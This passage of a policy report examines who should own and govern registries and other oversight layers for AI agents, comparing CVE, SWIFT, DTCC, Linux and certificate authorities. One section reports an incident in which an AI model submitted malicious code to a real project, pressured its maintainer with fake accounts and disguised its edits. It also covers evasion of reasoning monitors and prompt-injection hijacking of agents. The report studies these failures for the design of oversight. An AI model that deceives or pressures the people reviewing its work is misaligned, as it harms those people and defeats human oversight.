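Payment companies have a clearer interest in preventing fraud, since they often bear part of the cost. A card network could refuse payments by agents listed in a registry that kept admitting impostors. This wouldn't protect the glove order if the hospital paid by invoice, and it wouldn't affect agents that send messages and write code without buying anything.

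Agent makers therefore seem the most likely enforcers, because they choose the default settings. It would be safer if several of them kept separate lists of trusted registries and published their reasons for removing one. A registry could then survive an unfair removal by one maker, but not a well-founded decision by all of them. Even then, they would face Google's problem with Symantec. If a registry listed a third of all medical suppliers and an agent maker dropped it overnight, a hospital's purchasing agent from that maker could no longer find those suppliers, while a rival's agent could still order from them.

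## Would governments or users be better owners than foundations?

Companies and foundations run almost all of today's oversight layers, but a government could own one, and so could the hospitals and distributors that use it. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers the case for a government role. Chan expects companies to build most of what agents need without any push from governments.

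### What companies will build unprompted

Chan argues that customers will pay for agents they can control, so companies that sell agents have a reason to build spending limits, previews of risky actions and undo functions. Chan adds that website owners want to keep out spam but let in agents that buy things, so they have a reason to support identity checks.

But hardly anyone chooses an agent based on how much it adds to the risk of a failure across many companies at once. In one of Chan's examples, several businesses use the same AI company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker hijacks all of their agents by hiding an instruction on a supplier's website. If this happened to 500 hospitals, a hospital that had paid extra for a safer agent could still find no gloves left to buy.

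Companies could reduce this risk by pooling anonymised records of what their agents do, or by agreeing on a "circuit breaker" that pauses agents in an emergency. Chan thinks competition may make them reluctant to cooperate this closely. In finance, the US government stepped in only after disasters. Regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and the government created a council to watch for system-wide risks after the 2008 crisis.

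Chan is fairly optimistic that privately built layers will be secure, because large technology companies stake their reputations on security and led the move to encrypted websites. Chan is less sure that the layers will treat all agents fairly or work with one another, since a company might favour its own agents or make it hard for customers to leave.

According to the post, only one job clearly needs governments, and that is giving others a way to verify official IDs, so that the distributor could check an ID presented by the hospital's agent. Otherwise governments should watch for problems, for example by having consumer protection agencies test new agents. If private layers are failing, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them, or set up a public institution. Chan is cautious about going further because governments may lack the technical skill, and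 people may avoid a government system for fear of surveillance or censorship.

Events in 2026 mostly support the prediction about what companies would build. AWS, Okta and GoDaddy all offer identity services or registries for agents. The predicted gap also exists, since none of the Agentic AI Foundation's projects can stop someone else's agent in an emergency.

Chan saw no evidence yet of incompatible layers, but the rival standards from Microsoft and the Zenity group for checking agents' actions now provide some. Governments can watch a problem like that for a while, because companies can still merge the standards later. Waiting for evidence is much riskier with system-wide failures, because the first clear evidence may be the failure.

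The US government's main intervention in 2026, its June order to Anthropic, wasn't on Chan's list. The government used an off switch without building or owning anything.

### A list that one government pays for

Chan's post is mainly about who will build oversight layers, but somebody also has to pay for them ten or twenty years later. The CVE list of software flaws is a good test of public funding because the US government has paid for it for more than 25 years. The list gives each flaw a number, so a hospital's security scanner, a software distributor and a government agency can all identify it the same way. When the flaws in PHP leaked in October, people referred to them by their CVE numbers.

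Several bodies share the work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors and funds the list. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, operates it. A board of 24 people from companies, government and elsewhere gives advice, but MITRE has the final say on operations. Outside organisations authorised by MITRE's programme assign most of the numbers. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* reported 453 of these organisations.

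On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the board that its contract would expire the next day, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports.

Hartman, a senior CISA official, said there had been "no funding issue" and blamed contract administration. If so, unfinished paperwork at one agency nearly stopped a service used around the world, even though the money was available. If a registry for agents stopped this way, people might still be able to read the old entries, but nobody would be on duty to revoke an agent whose key had been stolen.

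The day after MITRE's warning, a group of longtime board members launched the CVE Foundation (2025), which they had been planning for a year. They objected to a global resource depending on a single government sponsor. The CVE Foundation (2025) later proposed moving to several funding sources, citing the precedent of ICANN, whose work also began with US government funding.

CISA replied with the opposite worry. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen warned of "industry capture" and argued that private bodies put shareholder value ahead of national security. This is a better argument against a company than against the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders. But the worry is reasonable, because a foundation funded by software companies could still be pressed to number their flaws late or describe them mildly.

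The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA seems to have moved it from leftover funds to a protected line in its budget. The CVE Foundation has begun to reconsider its plans.

The programme is still weak on accountability, though. Minutes from the CVE Board (2026) show that a member again asked to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and MITRE's staff again refused. A freedom of information request for the contract had gone unanswered by March. Andersen argues that CISA is accountable to the American people, but even the programme's board can't check what MITRE has promised to do or how much it costs.

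Organisations elsewhere have started to prepare for another scare. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own system for identifying flaws, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers product security and puts some duties on bodies that look after open-source code. CSO Online also reports talks about changing the law to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE's. Two numbers for one flaw would be a nuisance, but if agents had two registries, one might list the distributor's agent as safe after the other had revoked it.

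### Writing the agency's role into law

In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that the near-lapse had also prompted a proposal in Congress, which two members of the House of Representatives wanted to add to the annual defence bill as Amendment 812. In an analysis published by runZero (2026), Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to work at CISA, sets out what the amendment would change.

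| | CVE in mid-2026 | Under Amendment 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | MITRE operates it and CISA sponsors it | The US government, through CISA |
| Board | 21 members and three liaisons, mainly advisory | At most 15 members, with power to govern the programme |
| Who picks the board | CISA has no power of appointment | CISA's director appoints everyone without a permanent seat |
| Money | CISA pays from year to year | Money that Congress provides doesn't expire at the end of the year |

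At most seven of the 15 seats would be permanent, and CISA would have one of them. CISA's director would therefore appoint at least eight members of a full board and hold a ninth seat, for at least 60% of the total. The director would have to consider outside recommendations and could remove board members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. This limit on removal would give board members more protection than a platinum member's director has at the Linux Foundation.

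CISA has three of the 24 board seats, but Beardsley thinks it already has far more influence than that because it pays for everything. The amendment would make this influence explicit. It would also give the board real authority over the operator, which Beardsley badly wants so that the board can make MITRE update its website and improve its records.

The main danger is that other countries would see CVE as an American government service and rely on their own lists instead. Beardsley takes this worry seriously but points out that other countries cooperate happily with NASA. When members of the current board discussed an earlier draft from Congress in January, they were also uneasy about detailed legislation because they thought flexibility had helped the programme. CISA raised a similar concern, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta,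 2026). The House hadn't voted on the amendment when that article appeared in August.

A law could make funding more dependable, but it wouldn't ensure that CISA does the job well. The agency has had budget cuts and went more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its work on vulnerabilities, is leaving after almost six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). AI tools are also finding more flaws. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 new CVE records for 2026, up from about 67,000 by mid-September.

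In September, CISA published a plan to improve the CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) cites experts who liked the plan's aims but doubted that it would fix much. One of them, Tom Alrich, complained that a growing share of records have no machine-readable name for the affected software, so a hospital's scanner can't easily tell whether the hospital uses it. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck noted that CISA could already measure much of what it proposes to track but doesn't publish the results.

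CISA is also letting AI companies into the programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have temporary permission to number flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This should speed up numbering, but it gives CISA another reason to publish figures on quality, since both companies benefit when their models are seen to find many flaws.

The best case for a government owner is that it can pay for a service without having to please members or find customers, and the law can give outsiders a right to information and an appeal. CVE has had that kind of funding, but outsiders have had little of that legal protection. The main weakness is that the service depends on one country's politics, in which foreign users such as hospitals have no vote. A government can avoid some of this dependence by paying for work without owning the service, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency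 did with PHP's security audit.

### States can reach projects they don't own

Foundation ownership doesn't keep governments out. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, removed close to a dozen maintainers with links to Russia. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements", according to The Insider. The maintainers could return if they provided enough documentation.

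One of them had asked a senior colleague which requirements these were and got no answer. A reply in the Linux kernel mailing list thread *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* apologised for how the project had handled the removals and gave the reason for them. A company's employees can't be listed as kernel maintainers if the company is on the US Treasury's sanctions list, or is owned or controlled by a company that is.

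The project seems to have made mistakes. In early November, a reader noted in a comment on LWN, *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed* (2024), that one maintainer, Abylay Ospan, was back on the list. In December, geert (2024) complained in another comment, *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, that the Linux Foundation's lawyers still hadn't made a public statement or apologised to people removed in error. The foundation published general guidance, *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), on January 29, more than three months after the removals.

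US law probably left the foundation little choice about people who worked for sanctioned companies, but the foundation could still have explained the rule first and checked each case before acting. The Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions* explains that the restrictions cover almost all dealings with a sanctioned company, including work on open-source projects. A US foundation that ran an agent registry would therefore face the same problem. If the distributor's parent company went on the sanctions list, the registry would have to drop the distributor's sales agent, whatever the registry's members wanted.

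### Two networks that belong to their users

SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, is based in Belgium and owned by its users, so it is a good test of whether location or user ownership limits government influence. In the early 1970s, First National City Bank of New York was pressing other banks to use its messaging system, but many didn't want to depend on a competitor. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries set up SWIFT as a cooperative. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions.

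SWIFT regularly reallocates its shares according to how much each member spends on its services. Banks in each country then propose directors together. The six countries with the most shares can propose two each, the next ten can propose one each, and all the others share up to three, which makes

6 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 3 = 25 directors.

Sixteen countries can fill 22 of the 25 seats on SWIFT's board, although SWIFT has users in more than 200 countries and territories. A small bank in a small country has little more influence there than a silver member has at the Agentic AI Foundation. But votes at SWIFT at least depend on use and payment, unlike those on the Agentic AI Foundation's board.

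SWIFT charges for each message, with discounts for heavy users, and has sometimes returned part of a surplus as a rebate. Its owners gain little from high prices because they also pay them, but large banks could still set the discounts to suit themselves.

The National Bank of Belgium leads a group of central banks that oversee SWIFT. They rely mostly on persuasion and focus mainly on the network's safety and reliability. Other parts of government decide on sanctions.

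After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT's American data centre. Most customers found out only when newspapers reported it in 2006. SWIFT later rearranged its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed there, and the EU and the United States signed an agreement in 2010 on access to the records.

Governments have also used SWIFT to cut banks off. In 2012 an EU law forced it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. In 2018 the United States demanded that SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks again and warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it refused. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with these US sanctions, but SWIFT suspended some of the banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU gave SWIFT ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks.

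SWIFT is owned by its users and based in Belgium, but neither fact protected these banks. Its largest owners need access to dollars, so the United States could put pressure on the cooperative through them. The EU's orders were at least public and named the banks, so the banks could contest them in court. Bank Mellat of Iran did, and in 2013 an EU court found that the sanctions against it weren't properly justified. An unpublished order, like the US directive to Anthropic, is much harder to challenge.

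The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) has much stronger supervision than SWIFT. Its subsidiaries complete most trades in American shares and hold the records of who owns them. The banks and brokers that use DTCC own its common shares, broadly in proportion to their use, and supply most of its directors. It has traditionally kept fees close to cost. But its subsidiaries must file changes to their rules and fees with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can reject or suspend the changes.

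Outsiders can appeal to the SEC too. In 2009 the depository stopped most of its services for shares in a small company, International Power Group, amid suspicion that people had sold some of them illegally. The company wasn't a member of DTCC, but in 2012 the SEC ruled that it was entitled to a fair procedure and sent the case back. The company had to wait two and a half years for that ruling, but the small distributor in the glove example would have no similar appeal if the Agent Name Service dropped it.

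### When users make good owners

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) offers a theory of why users own some organisations and investors own others. Hansmann asks which of the groups that deal with an organisation, such as customers, suppliers and investors, could own it at the lowest total cost.

Groups that don't own the organisation face risks in dealing with it. For example, it might overcharge them once they depend on it, or hide poor quality. The group that owns it avoids most of those risks, but has to watch the managers, bear the financial risk and settle disagreements among its own members.

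Let *O* be a group's cost of owning and *M* its cost of being an outsider. If group *j* is the owner, the total cost is

*T*ⱼ = *O*ⱼ + the sum of *M* for every other group.

The best owner is the group with the lowest *T*. We can try this on the registry with invented costs, in millions of dollars a year, assuming that outsiders face the same cost whoever the owner is:

| Group | Cost as an outsider (*M*) | Cost as the owner (*O*) | Total if it owns the registry (*T*) |
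|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of agents | 2 | 1 | 1 + 9 + 4 = 14 |
| Hospitals | 9 | 6 | 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 |
| Suppliers | 4 | 5 | 5 + 2 + 9 = 16 |

In this example, the hospitals should own the registry because they would lose the most if they didn't, though the makers of agents are the cheapest group to organise because there are only a few of them. If disagreements among the hospitals raised their cost of owning the registry above $8 million, the makers would become the better owners.

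Hansmann stresses these disagreements and finds that ownership works best when the owners want much the same thing. This helps explain why user ownership works at SWIFT and DTCC. A bank that sends a payment today will receive one tomorrow, and most brokers both buy and sell, so a rule that favours one side doesn't help any of them for long. But the hospital always buys from the distributor, so they would disagree about who should pay for the 18,000 extra boxes of gloves, and again after every similar mistake.

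Users could therefore own a registry more easily if it stuck to matters that buyers and sellers agree on, such as keeping out impostors and revoking stolen keys quickly, and left disputes over particular orders to somebody else. It would also help if its members used it often. A hospital that places orders every night has a reason to learn how the registry works and to vote, but a family that uses an agent to book one holiday a year does not.

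User-owners may also try to keep out their competitors. The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, had rules that let members make it hard for rival papers in the same city to join. The US Supreme Court struck those rules down in 1945. A registry owned by the big medical suppliers could do the same to a new supplier, so it would need an outside supervisor like the SEC.

The best argument for user ownership is that it gives control of an oversight layer to the people who pay for it and suffer when it fails. The main weakness is that somebody has to organise thousands of users before they can own anything. SWIFT's founders were banks that already dealt with one another and shared a worry about First National City Bank. Hospitals have buying groups that could organise them, but many other users of agents have nothing similar.

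A non-profit foundation has no owner in Hansmann's sense, because nobody both controls it and may keep its profits. Hansmann thinks foundations suit customers who can neither judge the service nor organise themselves to run it. The family booking a holiday is closer to that position than a bank is.

### A private operator with a supervisor

A company could also own and run the layer under a regulator or a strict public contract. It would have an incentive to invest, and wouldn't need thousands of users to agree before it fixed something. The supervisor could cap the company's prices, hear appeals and, if necessary, give the work to someone else.

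Verisign runs the registry of .com domain names in roughly this way. It has a contract with ICANN, and an agreement with the US Commerce Department limits its prices. The registry has been very reliable, and website owners don't have to vote in its elections or attend its meetings.

But the supervisor has to be willing to use its powers. Verisign's contract with ICANN renews almost automatically unless it commits a serious breach, so competitors don't get a chance to offer a lower price. After the Commerce Department relaxed a price freeze in 2018, the yearly wholesale fee for a .com name rose 31%, from $7.85 to $10.26 by 2024. Millions of businesses can't easily leave the service. A company running an agent registry could be just as protected from competition, especially if it knew much more about the system than the officials supervising it. Regular bidding for the contract would help if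 the public body owned the name and the records and could hand them to the winner.

### Registries that claim to have no owner

Some designs try to avoid the question of ownership by keeping the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by many computers. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can copy each agent's registration to a public ledger, with its risk level and a fingerprint of its compliance record. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting through software, must approve changes to an agent's risk level or permissions.

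The best argument for this design is that no operator can quietly alter the record. The hospital and the distributor could both rely on the ledger even if they trusted neither each other nor any company in between. A biased operator would also find it harder to lose the distributor's application on purpose, since everyone could see each vote.

Even under user ownership, somebody has to decide who can vote. If members could buy votes, the largest AI companies could buy the most, and if each account got one vote, a single company could open thousands of accounts. In AAGATE, a relay service writes events to the ledger, so whoever runs that service could leave some out. The voting software also needs maintainers, who have much the same power as those of any other project.

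Voting is also too slow for emergencies. AAGATE has a "millisecond kill-switch", but a supervising AI agent controls it inside the system of the company that runs the agents. That system also contains the gateway that Huang and colleagues describe as a single chokepoint. This arrangement is sensible, because an agent could place a large mistaken order before a vote finished. But it means that the company controls the off switch and the ledger only records the decision.

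In 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, a cryptocurrency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain and was supposed to have no manager. Ethereum's leading developers wrote a software change to return the money, and most of the people running the network installed it. Users who objected kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic. Most investors were glad to get their money back, but they got it because a small group could organise a change to a ledger that nobody was supposed to control.

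## How does overseeing agents differ from running internet infrastructure?

The owner of an agent registry can learn from OpenSSL, PHP, SWIFT and the certificate authorities (CAs), but nobody designed them to oversee AI agents. Six differences could make the comparison misleading, though earlier infrastructure offers a good counterexample to most of them.

### Copying a registry that everyone consults

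Anyone who dislikes the direction of an open-source program can quickly copy its code, and the copy works as well as the original. A copied registry, however, works only if other companies consult it. Suppose a registry drops the hospital, and the hospital copies every entry in the public log to its own servers. The hospital now has a complete list of its suppliers' agents, but the suppliers' software still looks for the hospital in the original registry.

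Closing a registry would also cause problems sooner than ending maintenance of software that companies run themselves. When Kubernetes stopped maintaining Ingress NGINX, existing copies kept running while companies looked for a replacement. If a registry's servers stopped, the purchasing agent would immediately be unable to look up new suppliers.

People can fork a live ledger, as they did when Ethereum split in 2016. Both sides kept the full history, but most people went with the leading developers, so the objectors lost most of the people they might have traded with.

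Let's Encrypt is a stronger counterexample, since it overtook all its competitors combined within about four years. It could grow this fast because browsers accept certificates from every CA on their lists, so a website can change CAs without its visitors having to do anything. Registries would be just as easy to replace if purchasing agents accepted entries from any registry on a shared list. They are far from that now. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies that issue and check agents' identities use incompatible formats and different roots of trust.

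A live registry is therefore harder to replace than code, but how much harder depends on what developers program their agents to accept.

### Judging an order for 20,000 boxes

A computer can check who controls a domain, but it would have much more trouble judging whether 20,000 boxes of gloves is a sensible order. The purchasing agent that placed that order by mistake had a valid certificate, a current registration and permission to buy gloves. To notice the mistake, an overseer would have to know how many gloves the hospital uses and how many it had left. The overseer would also have to decide how many is too many, because a hospital preparing for an epidemic might really want 20,000 boxes.

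Hospitals have good reasons to keep this information private, since their orders reveal prices, shortages and sometimes which illnesses they are treating.

Delegation makes an outsider's job even harder. Suppose the hospital's agent asks a buying group's agent to find gloves, and that agent asks a shipping company's agent to arrange delivery. Each agent should get fewer permissions than the one before. But Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that carries a verifiable record of the whole delegation chain. Companies also describe permissions in different terms, so software can't reliably check whether the shipping company's agent has gained a permission the hospital never gave.

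Even identification is less advanced than the comparison with certificates suggests. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. From a shared key, the distributor may be able to tell which company is calling, but not which of its agents.

Browser makers also judge conduct, and Google used discretion when it decided to drop Entrust. But Google had months to decide about one company, and much of the evidence was public. Someone overseeing purchasing agents might have a second to decide about each of thousands of orders, using evidence that belongs to the hospitals.

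Much of the judging can stay with people who already see the traffic. The hospital could set a limit of 3,000 boxes at its own gateway, so no outsider would need to see the order. It might also use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it. The purchasing agent could prove that an order was within the hospital's limit without disclosing the limit. However, Otsuka and colleagues note that these methods can't show whether someone has manipulated the agent's reasoning.

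Some problems are visible only from outside any one organisation. Reid and colleagues warn of failures that arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. For example, a sales agent might add a few unwanted boxes to orders from each of 40 hospitals. No hospital would think much of it, so to find the pattern, someone would have to compare records from several hospitals, which would have to trust that person with their orders.

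### Paying for your own overseer

Bloomberg sponsors OpenSSL and benefits when OpenSSL's developers fix a bug, but those developers can't suspend Bloomberg's software. If AI companies paid for a registry, its staff would sometimes have to suspend agents belonging to the companies paying their salaries.

In 2020, Let's Encrypt had 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million. If five AI companies split the cost of a registry with the same staff and budget, each would pay about $670,000 a year. A company whose agents the registry had just suspended could leave and withdraw its fifth of the budget, which might mean losing two or three of the 13 staff. The registry's director could work this out, so the company could put pressure on the registry without making a threat.

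Overseers' financial dependence on the companies they oversee isn't a new problem. CAs pay their own auditors, and Mozilla, which depends on Google for most of its income, decides whether Firefox should trust Google's CA. None of the removals described earlier involved Google's CA, so they don't show how Mozilla would respond if that CA failed as badly as Symantec's did. DTCC can refuse service to the banks and brokers that pay for it, but the SEC can overturn its decisions.

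We therefore can't learn much from OpenSSL or PHP about whether a registry would do what its funders want. Certificate authorities and DTCC are better comparisons because they have power over some of the companies that pay them.

### When the check itself is down

Programs that use OpenSSL keep working if its website goes down, but when a service must approve every order, someone has to decide in advance what happens to the orders if the service goes down. Engineers say that a check "fails open" if actions go ahead without it and "fails closed" if they stop.

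A year has 8,760 hours. If a service works for a share *a* of the year, its downtime is

8,760 × (1 − *a*) hours.

The glove order depends on about five services: the model provider, the registry, the transparency log and the two companies' gateways. If they fail independently and the order needs all of them, the share of the year in which everything works is *a*⁵. For a hospital that places 100 orders a day, evenly spread, the results are:

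| What the order needs | Downtime a year | Orders affected a year |
|---|---|---|
| One service at 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes | About 37 |
| One service at 99.99% | 53 minutes | About 4 |
| Five services at 99.9% each | 43 hours 43 minutes | About 182 |
| Five services at 99.99% each | 4 hours 23 minutes | About 18 |

If the checks fail closed, the hospital's agent can't order anything during these hours. A single service at 99.9% availability is down for an average of 86 seconds a day. Outages that short would matter little, because the agent could try again. But if the year's downtime came all at once, it would last 8 hours 46 minutes, a whole night shift. Gloves can usually wait until morning, but the hospital would need someone who could still order an urgently needed drug by phone. Every other hospital that used the same registry would be phoning the same distributors that night. At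 99.99%, the year's downtime would last less than an hour even if it came all at once.

If the checks fail open, orders go through unchecked during an outage. This is a small risk when outages are accidental. Suppose one order in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that the check would have caught. With one service at 99.9%, the 37 orders that go unchecked each year would include such a mistake about once every 27 years, or about once every 270 years at 99.99%. But a thief who had stolen the distributor's key could wait for an outage, or cause one by flooding the registry with requests.

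Today's designs handle a lost connection to the oversight system differently. NVIDIA's OpenShell fails closed, so the agent freezes if its supervisor disconnects. The Agent Name Service draft fails partly open, so an agent that can't reach the log falls back to a weaker check.

Website certificates suggest a compromise. A certificate is valid for weeks, and a browser can check it without contacting the CA, so Let's Encrypt could go down for a weekend without most visitors noticing. A registry could copy this by giving each agent a signed pass that lasts 24 hours and renewing it every hour. An outage of up to 23 hours then wouldn't stop the hospital from dealing with the distributor, even if the check failed closed. But a thief with a stolen key and a valid pass could keep using them for up to 24 hours after the registry revoked the agent.

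Passes work for verifying an agent's identity but are much less useful for checking its conduct. A gateway can approve a spending limit in advance, but it can't inspect an order until the agent submits it.

### Agents that act on their reviewers

Unlike a certificate, which is just a file, an AI agent can act by itself. It can write messages, open accounts and submit code, and some of this may be aimed at the people who review its work.

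In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI also reports that when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

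AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. After three days, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and AISI stopped everything within an hour.

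The pressure on the maintainer resembles the attack on xz, so infrastructure maintainers have faced this tactic before. But Mythos 5 was trying to complete an exercise that the maintainer was blocking, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The conditions were unusual, though. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In some runs, a faulty task description also made the exercise look impossible by the intended route. No agent attacked AISI's own systems. The incident is good evidence that an agent may try to manipulate a reviewer who stands between it and its goal, but weak evidence that purchasing agents would attack a registry.

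Mythos 5 had mistakenly described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

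With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

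If these results hold more widely, a registry shouldn't certify agents by asking how they would behave, because an agent could give the right answer and then do the opposite during a difficult task.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning could also miss an attack. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file for AI coding assistants in the project, which a human developer might easily have added. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of another incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

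A monitor that is itself a language model has further weaknesses. Wibowo and Polyzos describe attacks that fill a model's limited working memory with harmless conversation until its safety instructions are pushed out. An agent might have the same effect on a monitor just by producing a very long log.

AISI's handling of the incident is more encouraging. AISI relies on AI companies to let it switch off safeguards and read models' full reasoning, yet it published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. Anthropic could have made AISI's work harder by withholding access, but it couldn't cut AISI's budget, because AISI is part of the UK government.

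### Deciding together whom to block

Competing companies often write code together. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that joint work on standards, safety testing and interoperability is often good for competition. Agreeing on whom to shut out is legally riskier. The Associated Press, for example, had to give up its rules against rival newspapers. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly blocked the distributor's sales agent, the distributor could make a similar complaint, even if the companies had a good safety reason.

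On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The case centres on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay urging companies to slow down together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

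The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These are allegations about the pace of development, not a court ruling about blocking agents, but a shared blocklist would raise a similar issue. An agent maker that stopped trusting a careless registry would face a fairly low antitrust risk if it acted alone, and a higher one if it had agreed to do so with its competitors.

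In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat agreements to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or give them special protection. One possible answer was that existing antitrust principles are good enough without an exemption. The experts also considered whether companies need clearer guidance from regulators.

Some guidance may be coming. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000.

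An antitrust exemption has some support in Congress, where senators tried to attach one to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has been hostile to AI companies' request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies could use a joint safety rule to keep out cheaper competitors.

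Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. Miller is less concerned, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies several ways to work together on safety.

Browser makers are the best counterexample, because they police certificate authorities without jointly deciding which ones to remove. Google and Mozilla made separate decisions about Entrust a month apart. Separate decisions can also be quick when the evidence is clear, as it was with eMudhra.

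This approach would be harder to use for agents. If one gateway blocked a thief's agent at 2 a.m., the thief could try a second gateway before anyone there had looked at the evidence. The first gateway's owner could immediately share what it had seen and let the other owners decide. But if they automatically copied its block every time, a court might treat that as a joint decision.

### Which lessons survive

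Of the lessons from internet infrastructure, those about money and staff apply best to overseeing agents. OpenSSL before Heartbleed and PHP before its October emergency both had too few people for the work. Such a shortage would cause problems sooner at a registry, which needs somebody on duty every night.

Certificate authorities (CAs) are the closest match overall, since they run live services and their mistakes hurt people who never chose them. Public logs would help outsiders catch a bad registry, much as they help catch a bad CA. A registry would also be tempted to delay revocation for its largest customers, as CAs have done. But these lessons are mainly about identity. CAs never had to read private orders, so their history is a poor guide to who should be allowed to read them.

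The lesson from NATS also applies to overseeing agents, so a foundation that takes over a registry should secure its name and web address at the start. But the open-source foundation model is much less reassuring for agent oversight, because users can't easily leave with a copy and the sponsors may be the companies that most need restraining.

The history of internet infrastructure has no precedent for an agent that tries to manipulate its reviewers without anyone telling it to, though the closest case is the attack on xz.

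## Which rules guard against capture, neglect and unaccountable power?

A company, a foundation, a government agency and a users' cooperative could all run an agent registry under the same charter, the document that sets out who decides what. But the charter's rules won't protect anyone if the owner can delete them. In 2016, the Linux Foundation's board rewrote the bylaws to take away individual members' right to elect directors. A protective rule therefore needs a safeguard against changes, such as requiring the consent of the people it protects.

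### Against capture

The simplest protection is a limit on seats per company, like the one on Kubernetes' steering committee. A2A began with a similar rule. According to *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, each company with the right to appoint a steering committee member could name one employee. The committee decides what replaces this arrangement after 18 months, so the first companies' employees decide how their successors are chosen.

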